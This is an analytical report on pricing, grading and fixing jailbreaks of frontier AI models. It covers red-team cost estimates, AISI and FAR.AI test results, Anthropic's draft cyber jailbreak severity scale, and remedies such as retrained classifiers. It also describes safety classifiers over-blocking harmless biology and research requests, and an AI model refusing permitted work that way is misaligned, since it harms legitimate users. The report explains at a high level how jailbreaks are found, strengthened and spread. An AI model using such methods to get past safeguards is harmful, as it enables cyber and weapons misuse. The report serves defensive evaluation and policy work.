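
The amounts depend heavily on how they are calculated. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* gives $24 for a cyber jailbreak of Grok 4.5, while the table gives $206. An attacker who ran the full reliability test on every candidate, instead of discarding weak ones early, would pay $954. The order of the models stayed the same in every variation the researchers tried, so the leaderboard is much better for comparing models than for predicting what an attacker would pay. Its prices also cover only the fees for using the models, not the attacker's time, the cost of building FAR.AI's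 tools or any accounts lost to bans.

The announcement also overstates the results when it says $58 was enough to get harmful information from Grok 4.5 in every domain. Neither the random search nor the red-teamer found a universal biological jailbreak for that model.

Even that may be partly due to the grading. When people checked a sample of answers, they found that the automated graders had missed 33% of the successful biological jailbreaks. If the graders missed the same share for every candidate, one that worked on all 72 biological requests would score about 67%, below the 75% bar. But the share must vary, because ten biological jailbreaks did pass on the older Grok 4.3. The error matters less for Fable 5 and Sol, because people who read 200 answers from their predecessors, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, found no successful jailbreaks that the graders had missed.

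FAR.AI also uses these attacks to define its Minimal Standard for Safeguards. To meet it, a model must have reasonable, up-to-date safeguards, so that no known or easily discovered jailbreak of these kinds reliably produces usable help with cyberattacks or weapons of mass casualty. Timm and colleagues argue that any leading developer can do this with defences that competitors have already publicly described and deployed. They say meeting the standard doesn't make a model secure, but failing it means better engineering would have prevented the jailbreaks. A developer that tolerates a jailbreak therefore can't easily claim a fix is impractical if its competitors already block the same technique.

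### Why two tests of GPT-5.6 Sol disagree

FAR.AI tested GPT-5.6 Sol in the week of 13 July 2026 and found no universal jailbreak. A few days earlier, OpenAI had reported that UK AISI found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of its testing. Some of them worked throughout long tasks such as developing exploits, and they appeared to leave the model's abilities intact.

Both results can be correct. FAR.AI used a fixed list of attacks and excluded methods that adapt to the model's responses, which are often stronger but too expensive to run on thousands of combinations. UK AISI's experts could adjust their attacks using live information from inside the safeguards. Before releasing the model, and so before FAR.AI's test, OpenAI had also worked to block the specific jailbreaks UK AISI reported, though UK AISI expected further testing to turn up similar ones.

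Together, the tests suggest that Sol stops people who combine well-known jailbreaks, but not a skilled team that studies its defences. The $14,200 estimate doesn't apply to such a team. If a specialist charged $300 an hour, six hours of work would cost $1,800, though developing the method beforehand could cost far more.

How much a developer spends on its own search is also a poor guide to what others will find. OpenAI used over 700,000 GPU-hours to search automatically for universal jailbreaks, which would cost over $700,000 even at a dollar an hour. With blocking switched off, Sol completed 83.0% of a set of cybersecurity tasks when using the best jailbreak from that search, compared with 83.6% without a jailbreak. With the safeguards on, Sol completed 10% using that jailbreak at first, and none after OpenAI strengthened the safeguards. UK AISI's testers still found other jailbreaks, often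 within hours.

### What a success rate means

A success rate of 3% could describe a jailbreak that always works on 3% of requests, or one that works 3% of the time on every request. The first is limited to those requests, but the second would give an attacker who tried a hundred times a 95% chance of getting an answer to any given request, if the tries were independent and nobody banned the account. A developer should therefore run the same request many times before deciding that a low success rate makes a jailbreak tolerable.

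Franco (2026), in *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, used an AI model to attack three Claude models with 7,826 harmful requests, ranging from misinformation to malware. No human expert took part. He tried two methods on every request for all three models, and counted an attempt as successful only if at least four of five AI judges considered the answer harmful. The attacks succeeded in 2.7% of attempts on Fable 5, 5.8% on Opus 4.8 and 8.2% on the newer Fable 5.1. Most of the stronger method's successes came within one or two rounds of revision.

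These figures are consistent with FAR.AI's failure to find a universal jailbreak for Fable 5. Most of Franco's requests weren't about weapons or hacking, where Anthropic has concentrated its safeguards, and a method that works on a few percent of requests is not universal.

The higher rate for Fable 5.1 is a reason not to assume that a newer model is harder to jailbreak, but the comparison is imperfect because Franco used a newer attacking model for it. FAR.AI's results for Grok are another reason. Grok 4.5 blocked all ten biological jailbreaks that the red-teamer's candidates had produced on Grok 4.3, but in every other domain it was about as vulnerable as Grok 4.3 or more vulnerable.

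Lenient grading can inflate these rates, as it did in the early jailbreak studies. For one method used on Opus 4.8, the judges confirmed only 15.5% of the successes the initial scoring had flagged.

### Blocked requests and banned accounts

Someone searching for a jailbreak normally fails many times before finding one, and each failure gives the developer a chance to notice. In OpenAI's tests on deliberately difficult examples, its monitoring for GPT-5.6 caught 94.8% of high-risk biological material and 80.6% of high-risk cyber material. OpenAI may review, restrict or ban an account that accumulates enough warnings. The thresholds vary between products and change over time, so outsiders can't tell how many times an attacker can fail before OpenAI acts.

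A jailbreak that evades the monitoring once will probably evade it again. The chance that five dangerous cyber exchanges in a row go undetected is therefore probably higher than the roughly 3 in 10,000 it would be if the monitoring caught each one independently with a probability of 80.6%. This makes monitoring much more effective against people still searching for a universal jailbreak than against those who already have one, and someone who copies a finished jailbreak from a forum may never trigger a warning.

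This weakens one common reason for tolerating a jailbreak. If finding it took thousands of suspicious requests, a developer may conclude that an attacker would be banned before finding it, but that holds only while the person who found it keeps it private.

### How a jailbreak becomes easier when nothing else changes

Publishing a working jailbreak reduces the effort most abruptly, because nobody else has to repeat the search, as UK AISI's 10-minute result showed. Developers often block the exact wording of popular jailbreaks, but Timm and colleagues found that the underlying ideas usually persist in a new form. FAR.AI says a person could find the components of some of its successful jailbreaks in about 15 minutes with an ordinary web search.

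A weak jailbreak can also be the starting point for a strong one. Anthropic reported in 2025 that government testers had built an automated system that gradually improved attacks, and had used it to turn a less effective jailbreak into an effective universal one. A developer that tolerates a jailbreak because it seldom works, or works on only a few requests, should consider whether an automated search could strengthen it, and can test this by running such a search from that jailbreak.

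AI models also do work that used to require an expert. Franco ran his attacks on his institute's own computers, using freely available models with their refusals removed, so no AI company could have banned him for using them. He switched to a stronger attacking model when one became available between the two rounds of his study. Attackers can do the same, so a jailbreak that took too much work for a novice last year may be manageable now, even if the developer hasn't changed the safeguards.

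Defenders can use the same tools, and OpenAI says it will keep searching automatically for jailbreaks while GPT-5.6 is in use. But Davies expects attacks to keep getting more sophisticated, because in two years of testing his team has developed better methods every time the defences improved.

### Results that outsiders can't grade

Testers usually, and rightly, withhold a working universal jailbreak because publishing it would help attackers, so outsiders have to judge it from a summary. OpenAI's July 2026 account of UK AISI's jailbreaks for GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, doesn't give the number of requests the jailbreaks worked on or how often they succeeded. Readers can tell that the finding is serious because UK AISI is a capable and independent tester. If an unknown researcher had made the same claim with the same details, readers couldn't tell whether the problem was grave or exaggerated.

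The earlier finding about GPT-5.5 was easier to interpret. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, the jailbreak worked on every malicious cyber request that OpenAI supplied, including multi-step tasks. FAR.AI likewise withheld its prompts but published the number of requests, the pass mark and the graders' error rates. It also offers the full report to governments, AI developers and established security researchers, who can check the results.

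In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave complain that developers assess outside reports privately and have an incentive to play down their severity. Gleave runs FAR.AI, which tests models for several developers, so he knows the process firsthand but also has an interest in a larger role for outside testers. Their concern is a reason not to treat a developer's dismissal of a withheld jailbreak as conclusive. The finder's own description isn't conclusive either.

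### What a failed search shows

A successful search for a jailbreak puts an upper limit on the effort required to find one. If UK AISI breaks a model in six hours, six hours is enough for people with its skills and access. A failed search gives a lower limit, but only for people who search in the same way.

We can calculate this limit from FAR.AI's random search. If none of 1,000 random candidates works, we can be 95% confident that fewer than about 3 in 1,000 of the possible combinations do. With more than 100 million combinations, there could still be hundreds of thousands of working jailbreaks. An attacker choosing at random would have trouble finding one, but the red-teamer's results for Grok and Gemini show how much faster an experienced person can be. The calculation also doesn't cover jailbreaks made from other components.

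No similar calculation is possible for human testers because they don't choose their attacks at random. A long search by skilled people with inside information is better evidence than a short one by amateurs, but how much better is a matter of judgment. Anyone who relies on a failed search should at least know which model version and domain it covered, whether the testers could adapt their attacks, and what they would have counted as success.

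A fix also makes an earlier measurement out of date. After UK AISI jailbroke GPT-5.5, OpenAI updated the safeguards several times, but The Decoder reports that the institute couldn't verify how well the final version worked. The six-hour figure applies to the safeguards before those updates. OpenAI would need someone to try jailbreaking the updated model before it could claim that doing so takes longer.

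## Scoring the severity of a jailbreak

A developer may know what a jailbreak unblocks, whom it helps and how hard it is to find, and still disagree with others about its severity. In June 2026, Anthropic and the US government reached opposite conclusions about a jailbreak of Fable 5. Anthropic then began drafting a severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners in Glasswing, its security programme. It hoped a shared standard would help developers decide which jailbreaks to deal with first and describe the risk to governments consistently.

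### Anthropic's draft scale

Anthropic published an early draft of the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale in July 2026 and does not appear to have revised it since. The scale covers only cyberattacks and has five levels: CJS-0 (informational), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) and CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times as serious as the one below.

Assessors score a jailbreak on four axes.

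| Axis | What assessors judge | Low score | High score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Capability gain (G) | How far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools | No further (0) | Expert-level output, or a large speed-up for experts, with severe consequences (4) |
| Breadth (B) | How many distinct targets, tasks or types of attack it works on | A single vulnerability (0) | Many targets and types of attack |
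| Ease of weaponization (W) | How little effort and skill it takes to turn the known technique into a working attack | Skilled prompting and many retries | Works at the first or second try |
| Discoverability (D) | How easily an attacker can obtain the technique | Months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it secret (0) | Already public, or so easy to find that it might as well be |

They then add up the scores and convert the total into a level:

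total = G + B + W + D, if G is above 0

level = CJS-0, if G is 0

Anthropic describes the scale as logarithmic in spirit. Adding points on a logarithmic scale means multiplying the quantities they represent, which seems roughly right for risk. If twice as many attackers can use a jailbreak on twice as many targets, it might do four times the damage. But a plain sum would still give points to a jailbreak that adds nothing if it were well known and easy to use. Anthropic's rule that scoring ends when the gain is zero prevents this.

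Capability gain concerns skill at hacking, while ease of weaponization concerns skill at using language models. A jailbreak would score high on gain and low on ease if it took an experienced prompter a week to get working but then produced exploits that would impress a professional hacker. Assessors also lower the gain score if the model produces many useless results along with the good ones, since the attacker then needs expertise to tell them apart.

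Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*, gives an example from each end of Anthropic's scale. A publicly shared prompt that switches off a model's safety behaviour for many offensive tasks is CJS-4. A jailbreak is CJS-0 if it produces the kind of harmless demonstration found in ordinary tutorials on SQL injection, a common attack on databases.

Assessors may raise the calculated level but never lower it. They might raise it because the developer has no prospect of a fix, or because the jailbreak is much more dangerous when combined with another unfixed one. The ban on lowering stops a developer from arguing for a lower rating after the calculation, though it could still get one by scoring an axis more leniently. It is unclear whether assessors may raise the level of a jailbreak whose scoring stopped at zero gain. They should be able to, since a jailbreak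 that is useless on its own might supply a step that another one is missing.

The discoverability axis has a more serious problem, which is that two assessors could give the same jailbreak opposite scores. Under the draft, a jailbreak scores 0 if a trusted reporter keeps it confidential, even if another team could find it in an afternoon, but a jailbreak so easy to find that it might as well be public gets the maximum score. For a jailbreak like the one the UK AI Security Institute found in GPT-5.5 within six hours, the time other people would need to find it is a better guide than whether the first finder keeps it secret.

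### The Log4Shell example

Anthropic scores three versions of its hypothetical jailbreak that gets a model to find Log4Shell, the flaw in logging software. Two are set in December 2021 and assume that no other tool or model can find the flaw. The third is set in the present, where the capability gain is zero and the jailbreak drops to CJS-0, although the model does the same thing in all three.

Log4Shell can still do harm despite the zero. An unpatched server is as vulnerable as it was in 2021, but an attacker no longer needs a jailbroken model to learn about the flaw.

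The result depends on how much of the attack the assessor scores. A scanner can detect Log4Shell, but it doesn't adapt an exploit to a particular company's systems, run it and work out what to do next. If a jailbroken model did all of that for a novice, the assessor should compare it with tools that do the same. Otherwise an agent that carries out whole attacks could score zero because each flaw it uses is well known.

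Capability gain also doesn't usually fall to zero on the day a flaw becomes public. Attackers can write exploits from public vulnerability reports or by studying the patch, which is Anthropic's stated reason for blocking Fable 5 from generating exploits automatically. For days or weeks after disclosure, a model that can write the exploit before defenders can install the patch is still valuable to an attacker.

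### The same technique on a stronger model

For someone reviewing a tolerated jailbreak, it is more useful to do the opposite and score the same technique again on a stronger model. Anthropic has turned off the safeguards on several models and tested them on the same hacking tasks, which gives an idea of how much a jailbreak could unblock on each.

| Task | Opus 5 | Mythos 5 | Mythos 5.1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
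| Working exploits for known Firefox flaws, out of 250 attempts | 131 | 221 | 245 |
| Open-source targets on which the model gained control of the program | 4 | 13 | 17 |
| Attempts on open-source software that found at least a crash | 79.4% | 80.0% | 78.7% |

The last row hardly changes across the three models, so a jailbreak that only gets the model to find crashes would help an attacker about as much on any of them. One that gets the model to write exploits would help much more on Mythos 5.1 than on Opus 5. These are upper estimates, since a jailbreak may make the model worse at the task, and the Firefox test left out some of the browser's defences.

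Suppose a developer has tolerated a public jailbreak that gets a model to write exploits, and the jailbreak still works on a new model. The change of model affects the score on each axis differently.

Capability gain rises if the new model can do things that existing tools can't. Zhu and colleagues found that stronger Claude models also kept more of their ability when jailbroken, so the gain can grow faster than the model's normal scores. Reliability also raises the score, because an attacker whose exploits work 98% of the time has fewer failed ones to sort through than an attacker whose exploits work half the time. But if rival models have improved just as much, the gain may not change.

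A jailbreak's breadth can rise as the model improves, even if it gets past the safeguards on the same requests as before. Many of those requests add nothing to its breadth on a weak model because the resulting code doesn't work. A stronger model writes working code for more of them, so the same technique covers more targets.

Ease of weaponization usually rises too, because a stronger model completes more of the task itself and the attacker needs fewer retries. Stronger models are also better at interpreting complicated jailbreaks.

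Discoverability depends much more on who knows the technique than on how strong the model is. An old jailbreak has usually had time to spread, and a developer can't make a published technique secret again. If the developer blocks the technique on a model, the jailbreak no longer needs a score for that model.

This re-scoring is especially important for old jailbreaks because the total is zero whenever the gain is zero, whatever the other scores are. A public, easy technique that works on many tasks would score high on breadth, ease and discoverability, so if a new model gives attackers even one point of gain, the total jumps from 0 to 1 + B + W + D. Part of the jump is real, because a small advantage matters more when everyone can have it, but part of it comes from rounding the gain to a whole number. A small disagreement about whether the gain is 0 or 1 could therefore change the rating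 a lot.

Under the draft, assessors who find zero gain need not score the other axes. A developer that plans to leave a jailbreak open would do better to score all four, so that it knows which of its harmless jailbreaks could become serious as soon as a stronger model arrives.

### Which tools to compare with

The baseline on the CJS scale moves, because assessors compare the jailbreak with the tools available at the time of assessment, including scanners, public exploit frameworks and comparable resources that anyone can use. By contrast, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) suggests a fixed baseline for its novel-weapons threshold, such as a world with only the best AI models of 2023.

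The argument for a moving baseline is that it measures what closing the jailbreak would achieve. If an attacker can get the same help elsewhere with the same effort, blocking it in one model protects nobody. *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, adds that capabilities that are advanced today may later become common defensive practice. A scale that compared every model with the tools of 2023 would eventually rate almost every cyber jailbreak as a large gain, so developers could no longer use it to decide which to fix first.

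The argument for a fixed baseline is that a moving one can miss the total risk from several models. Suppose three companies release models that can all be jailbroken into writing the same kind of exploit. Each company compares its model with the other two, finds no gain and leaves the jailbreak open. If all three closed it, attackers would lose the capability, but the moving baseline gives no company a reason to close it first. Against a fixed baseline, such as the tools of 2023, all three jailbreaks would score high, and each company would have to explain why it was tolerating one.

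The draft doesn't rule out counting what other models do when jailbroken, which would make a moving baseline particularly easy to abuse. A technique that works on every company's model could score zero on all of them, because each developer could point to the others' failures. A more sensible baseline would count only what rival models do in response to ordinary requests. Models with published weights are an exception, since nobody can recall them and users can remove their refusals.

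A developer can also change the baseline. Anthropic partly blocked Fable 5 from looking for vulnerabilities in source code, but it lets Fable 5.1 do this for any user. Once that help is available without a jailbreak, a jailbreak that provides only the same help on another model has little or no capability gain.

Anthropic answers the objection about pointing at others by saying that defenders need to find the same flaws to fix them. It notes that security researchers have long held that defenders gain more than attackers when people find flaws and disclose them responsibly, a view the US government broadly shares. Blocking can also get in the way of legitimate research. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* reports that when its author asked Fable 5 about research on jailbreaks, the classifier switched him to an older model.

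This reply is convincing for finding vulnerabilities and much less so for writing ransomware. In its classification of cyber requests, Anthropic prohibits a group of uses, including ransomware, sabotage and malware, because they help attackers far more than defenders. If a jailbreak gets Fable to write ransomware that other models can also write, it may score zero on the CJS scale, but few defenders would lose anything if Anthropic closed it. The decision to fix such a jailbreak should depend on how much defenders would lose, which the scale doesn't measure.

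Defenders also have other ways to get help. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) invites organisations doing beneficial security work to apply for Mythos through a recently expanded verification programme. A company with this access loses less when the public model blocks its requests. An unpaid volunteer who maintains open-source software may find it harder to qualify.

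The two baselines measure different things, so it makes sense to record a score for each. If a jailbreak scores high against the tools of 2023 but zero against today's, the industry as a whole has given attackers something new, and the developer should raise it with its competitors and the government. Scorers should also check that the comparison with today's tools is fair. A rival model that finds a flaw once in twenty attempts, or that only a few trusted partners may use, isn't an equal substitute for one that finds it every time and is open to everyone.

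### Lessons from software vulnerabilities

Anthropic modelled its scale on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates software flaws from 0 to 10. According to Resilient Cyber, a security newsletter, the comparison is right in one important respect, because developers can't eliminate jailbreaks any more than software companies can eliminate bugs, and both need a common way to say which ones matter most.

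CVSS also shows how a severity score can be misused. Its base score describes how bad a flaw could be in theory, but organisations came to use it to decide what to fix first. Resilient Cyber cites research finding that choosing by CVSS severity alone was no better than choosing at random. The US cybersecurity agency CISA has since replaced its CVSS-based repair rules for federal agencies with a decision framework that takes account of whether attackers are using a flaw and whether the affected system is exposed. Another system, EPSS, estimates the probability that attackers will exploit a flaw within 30 days. Organisations that use it can reportedly cover the same risk with an eighth of the repair work.

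Anthropic's scale has a similar gap. None of its axes measures whether anyone is using the jailbreak to attack people, and discoverability is only an indirect guide to this. The gap should be easier to fill than it was for software, because a developer that runs its own model can search its records for the technique. Assessors could treat signs of real attacks as a reason to raise the level, since the draft's list of reasons is open-ended.

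Resilient Cyber also wants scores to reflect where the model is running. The same technique could be a nuisance in a customer-service chatbot but a disaster in an agent that controls a company's servers. The setting matters a great deal when an outsider hijacks someone else's AI system, but less for the threat Anthropic had in mind, where the attacker is the user and chooses what the model can access.

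In other ways, comparing jailbreaks to software flaws can mislead. A CVSS base score can stay the same for years because it describes a particular flaw in particular software, whereas a CJS score describes a technique, a model and a set of rival tools, any of which can change within months. Thousands of customers have to install a software patch, and they do so in their own time, but an AI developer can update a classifier for all its users at once. The main drawback is that the updated classifier blocks some harmless requests.

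### Other ways to grade a jailbreak

CNAS proposed four axes of its own in late June 2026, shortly before Anthropic announced its scale. Universality and diffusion correspond fairly closely to breadth and discoverability. Universality also distinguishes jailbreaks that work in one domain from those that work in several. Diffusion distinguishes publishing the general technique from publishing a ready-made prompt, which more people could use. The "unlocks" axis covers both how dangerous the content is and whether attackers could have got it elsewhere.

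The remaining CNAS axis, depth, has no direct equivalent on Anthropic's scale. It describes whether a jailbreak works for a single answer, a conversation or a long agentic task. Depth hardly matters on an older model that can't complete long tasks, but on a newer one it may determine whether an attacker gets a few tips or a finished attack. UK AISI needed hours to develop a jailbreak for single exchanges with Fable 5 and days to extend it to agentic work, so a jailbreak that works for single exchanges won't necessarily work for agentic tasks. Anyone scoring an old jailbreak on a more capable model should test its depth again.

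CNAS doesn't assign points or explain how to combine its axes. This avoids implying more precision than the evidence supports, but two officials could assess every axis the same way and still disagree about how strongly to respond.

The AI bug bounty programme 0DIN scores jailbreaks from 0 to 10. According to its *Jailbreak Evaluation*, the score reflects how many models and companies a jailbreak affects, how many subjects it works on and how dangerous the answers are. A technique that works on every company's model therefore scores higher at 0DIN, but it could score lower on Anthropic's scale if assessors counted the other models as existing tools. 0DIN's scale is better for spotting industry-wide problems.

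Neither Anthropic's scale nor its examples cover biology. Capability gain would carry over easily, but ease of weaponization would not, because a biological attacker with a good answer still faces months of laboratory work. 0DIN has an anthrax test that checks answers for signs of weapons-related content and accepts those that score 70% or more. This kind of test can establish that a jailbreak got past the safeguards, but it is weaker evidence of severity, since an answer can cover the right subjects but be wrong, or repeat published information.

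### Severity claims at launch

Developers have begun to mention severity when they release a model. In the system card for Fable 5.1, the safety report released with it on 1 September 2026, Anthropic stated that it had found no evidence of a critical jailbreak in that model, and that this was still true of Fable 5 and Opus 5. As an example of a critical jailbreak, it describes a universal one that is easy to find and easy to turn into an attack, on a model that gives attackers a lot of help.

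This claim is narrower than it may sound, because a jailbreak one level down, at CJS-3, would be consistent with it. Anthropic gave no CJS level for any of the weaknesses its testers reported. If assessors follow the draft and score a confidential jailbreak 0 for discoverability, even a universal jailbreak found by a government tester could fall short of Anthropic's example.

A finding of "no evidence" also depends on how much testing was done. The testing company Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours on Fable 5.1 and sent it more than 6,500 requests, and 10a Labs sent over 6,700 prompts. Neither obtained a working attack from Fable 5.1 alone. An automated attacker from Gray Swan got useful information in response to 2 of 200 harmful or dual-use questions. This is a reasonable amount of testing for a launch, but Trajectory Labs' 74 hours are less than a twentieth of the 1,700 hours that testers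 spent on Anthropic's weapons classifiers in the study published in January.

Trajectory Labs reported 11 possible breaks. Anthropic concluded that one was permitted behaviour and six led to no working exploit. In the other four, testers got an exploit only when a second, weaker model supplied the crucial steps. Anthropic expects that weaker models would do about as well by themselves. If so, the capability gain is zero and the finding is informational. The whole rating depends on this expectation, which Anthropic could check by giving the same four tasks to the weaker model alone, much as it compared Fable 5 with other models after the Amazon report.

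Changes in policy make it hard to compare one launch with the next. The new policy allows Fable 5.1 to look for vulnerabilities in source code, so a tester who gets it to do so has not found a jailbreak. Gray Swan's attacker got the model to identify known vulnerabilities in test files and, in some cases, to write inputs demonstrating them. The new policy allows all of this. Some of what counted as a jailbreak in June would not count in September, so a shorter list of jailbreaks doesn't prove that the safeguards are stronger. Anthropic's reason for the change is defensible, since people with access to source code are more often defenders, and the policy still blocks the same search in compiled programs.

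Anthropic places Mythos 5.1, the same model with fewer safeguards, in the lower of its two cyber risk tiers, but says it is getting closer to the upper tier, where a model carries out whole operations alone and develops new forms of attack. As models approach the upper tier, a universal and easily found jailbreak becomes more likely to count as critical, even if the technique hasn't improved.

### Who should do the scoring

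In all these cases, the developer assessed its own model. Resilient Cyber argues that a scale owned by the companies it applies to will face the same doubts as one that software vendors ran for their own products. Those doubts matter most for capability gain, because it requires the most judgment of the four axes and a score of zero on it determines the rating without further assessment.

Mowshowitz (2026) makes a similar complaint about other safety judgments in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a review of the system card for Anthropic's November models. He describes a process in which test scores go up and the company then decides whether the model has crossed a threshold. He thinks the decisions are mostly good, and he agreed with the one on biology, but he wants Anthropic to say what result would have changed it. The same demand makes sense for severity. A developer could state before testing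 which rival models it will compare against and how close their results must be for a jailbreak to score zero.

Developers have advantages as assessors. They have records of how people use their models, versions of those models without safeguards, and staff who know the classifiers well. An outside assessor would need some of this access, and the developer would have to trust it with working jailbreaks.

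Resilient Cyber favors placing the scale with an established industry body such as OWASP, which publishes widely used lists of software risks and is developing a broader scoring system for AI vulnerabilities. The author is a founding member of that project, so he isn't a neutral judge of where the scale belongs. Anthropic, Google and Microsoft are also represented there, alongside NIST, the NSA and others, so moving the scale to OWASP would reduce the developers' influence but not remove it.

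CNAS proposes that two US government bodies, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the National Security Agency, receive reports of jailbreaks, reproduce them, test them on models from across the industry and judge their severity. Testing every company's model with the same technique would directly address the problem of developers pointing at each other, because the government could see when several of them had left the same vulnerability unfixed. But governments have their own interests, and the dispute over Fable 5 was partly about whether officials had judged the jailbreak correctly. No matter who does the scoring, publishing the four axis scores and the tools used for comparison would let others see where they disagree, without revealing how the jailbreak works.

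## Fixing a jailbreak: options, costs and time

A severity rating helps a developer decide which jailbreaks to fix first, but not how to fix them. Some fixes take a day and others take months, and most make the model worse for legitimate users. The time a fix takes matters even for jailbreaks a developer chooses to leave open, because the developer usually assumes it could close them quickly if they became dangerous.

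### From the first report to a working fix

A developer first has to find out that the jailbreak exists. Anthropic reads researchers' reports, searches past conversations for harmful exchanges that its classifiers missed, and works with threat-intelligence companies to monitor public forums and black markets for new jailbreaks. In June 2026, it announced that it was creating a team to watch its main reporting channels around the clock.

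Staff then try to reproduce the jailbreak, which may work on one try and fail on the next. *ACL 2025 Tutorial LLM Guardrails Security LLMSec* (2025), a set of teaching slides, says that the extra software around a model makes results even harder to reproduce. Staff may need to test the jailbreak dozens of times, on the same versions of the model and safeguards that the researcher used, before they can fairly dismiss a report.

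Next, assessors grade the jailbreak. Anthropic lets them raise the rating if the jailbreak will take a long time to patch, so someone has to estimate that time before the rating is final.

If the lasting fix will take a while, the developer needs an interim measure. In October 2024, Anthropic planned to reinforce the model's safety rules through prompting whenever it couldn't patch a jailbreak immediately. This is fast but probably one of the weaker measures, since a jailbreak works by getting the model to disregard its rules. The developer can also ban accounts that use the technique. For the most severe class, such as a jailbreak that attackers are using to devastate power grids or banks, Anthropic now says it will start deploying preliminary mitigations as soon as it confirms the severity.

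The lasting fix is often a retrained classifier, and staff have to test it properly. If a jailbreak used to work on one try in ten, ten failed attempts in a row after the fix are weak evidence that the fix worked, because that would happen 35% of the time even if it had done nothing. It takes 29 failed attempts in a row to bring that chance below 5%. Staff should also try reworded versions of the jailbreak, as an attacker would. OpenAI says it reproduces, mitigates and retests the jailbreaks people report in GPT-5.6.

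Finally, the developer decides whom to tell. Anthropic has promised to notify the US government of significant jailbreaks and to share the new safeguards so officials can test them. Other developers may also need to know, since the same technique often works on their models.

### What each remedy covers and whom it hurts

Developers have published times for only a few of these remedies, so several times below are estimates based on how each remedy works.

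| Remedy | Time needed | What it stops | Who bears the cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Blocking one pattern | Hours to days | The known wording and close copies | Almost nobody |
| Retraining a classifier on variants | Days to weeks | The technique and, less reliably, related ones | Some people with similar but harmless requests |
| Widening the safety margin | Hours to days | Jailbreaks in one subject that only just get past the classifier | Everyone with harmless questions near that subject |
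| Sending blocked requests to a weaker model | Immediate once a classifier is running | Only what the classifier catches | People who need the stronger model |
| Identity checks | Probably months to build | Misuse by people who can't pass the check | Legitimate users without an established organisation |
| Withdrawing the model | Hours | Every jailbreak of that model on the developer's service | All its users |

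Blocking a pattern gives developers more time but seldom solves the problem. FAR.AI's tests showed that the idea behind a blocked jailbreak usually still works in a new form.

To block more than a jailbreak's exact wording, developers usually retrain on variants. A language model generates many variants of one or a few observed jailbreaks, and the developer trains a classifier to block them all. Peng and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Rapid Response*, using a benchmark they had built. Retraining substantially reduced the success of jailbreaks, including kinds the classifier hadn't seen, while refusals of harmless requests rose modestly. Anthropic, which helped to fund the work, adopted the method for its ASL-3 safeguards and acknowledges that it works less well against unfamiliar jailbreaks. The paper is good evidence that a fast fix is possible but weaker evidence that the fix will last,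 because the benchmark's attacks, unlike those of real attackers, don't change in response to the defence.

Some jailbreaks reveal a design flaw in the safeguards that retraining isn't enough to fix. In 2025, British and American government testers found a range of weaknesses in Anthropic's classifiers. Anthropic patched some of them individually, but one universal jailbreak led it to restructure its safeguards to withstand the whole class of attack. The restructuring presumably took much longer than a patch, though Anthropic didn't publish how long.

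Sending a blocked request to a weaker model makes blocking less disruptive, because the user still gets an answer, so a developer can block more requests. It does not itself catch more jailbreaks. The weaker model must lack the dangerous ability, or an attacker can use that model instead. By August 2026, Anthropic was sending Fable 5's blocked biology requests to Opus 5, which it considers less capable in biology. A developer that upgrades the fallback model should check that the new one also lacks the dangerous ability.

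Identity checks are useful where the same request is legitimate from one person and dangerous from another. Penetration testers, for example, write exploits as part of their job, but Anthropic expects to keep blocking this work in Fable 5 until it has better ways to limit access to those it knows to be trustworthy. For its biology safeguards, Anthropic checks that an organisation is legitimate, has basic security and has followed its usage policy. It can then exempt the organisation from some classifiers, monitor its use and turn the classifiers back on if it suspects misuse. The checks favour organisations that already have a relationship with Anthropic.

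In an emergency, a developer without such checks also has cruder options, such as suspending the model for everyone. Anthropic had to do this in June 2026, when the US government ordered it to keep foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and it couldn't verify nationality in real time.

### The price of a wide safety margin

A classifier with a wide safety margin can block a lot of harmless use. Anthropic updated Fable 5's biology classifier in August 2026, and Fable 5 now answers about 85% of the biology requests that the launch classifier would have sent to the weaker model. Anthropic checked that the new classifier would still generally catch harmful requests and those relevant to dual-use research, so the company evidently considers most of the newly answered requests safe.

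Many of the people affected had no connection with weapons research. Anthropic expects the update to help people who want to interpret lab results, understand symptoms or learn biology, as well as health professionals with clinical questions. These users had worse service for the roughly six weeks that Fable 5 was available between its June launch and the update. Anthropic doesn't say how many people were affected, so it's hard to tell how much harm this did.

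In return, everyone else got the model earlier. Anthropic could instead have held Fable 5 back until it had a more precise classifier, which it thought would take weeks or months. The exchange seems reasonable for programmers, who gained a better model, but poor for doctors, who had to wait either way, though they still had the weaker model's answers.

Widening a margin is much quicker than narrowing it again. A developer can widen it by making an existing classifier more sensitive, but Anthropic's staff needed several weeks of rewriting rules, consulting experts and retraining to narrow one without letting dangerous requests through. A developer that widens the margin in response to a jailbreak should therefore expect to block more harmless requests for weeks, even if the emergency lasts a day.

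The average block rate can also obscure how often heavy users are blocked. At the rates Cunningham and colleagues reported for Anthropic's weapons classifiers, someone who sent 200 harmless requests a day would have been blocked at least once on about half of all days with the older classifiers, and on about one day in ten with the newer ones, if the blocks were random. In practice, the blocks mostly affect chemists and biologists, so most people notice nothing while a few can hardly use the model for their work.

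Even a better classifier will still divert some legitimate requests. After the update, Fable 5 still sends questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design to the weaker model, and Anthropic concedes that Fable 5 isn't yet usable for professional biology research or drug development. It cites captopril, a blood-pressure drug that scientists developed by isolating toxic parts of snake venom. A request about such a toxin may look the same whether it comes from a drug developer or a poisoner. Anthropic's solution is to verify who is asking, through a programme that gives life scientists access to its models with more permissive safeguards.

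### How long fixes have taken

Developers rarely publish the time between a confirmed report and a working fix. The table collects the main public cases.

| Case | Time to fix | Outside check of the fix |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CAISI's attack on ChatGPT Agent | One business day | Unknown |
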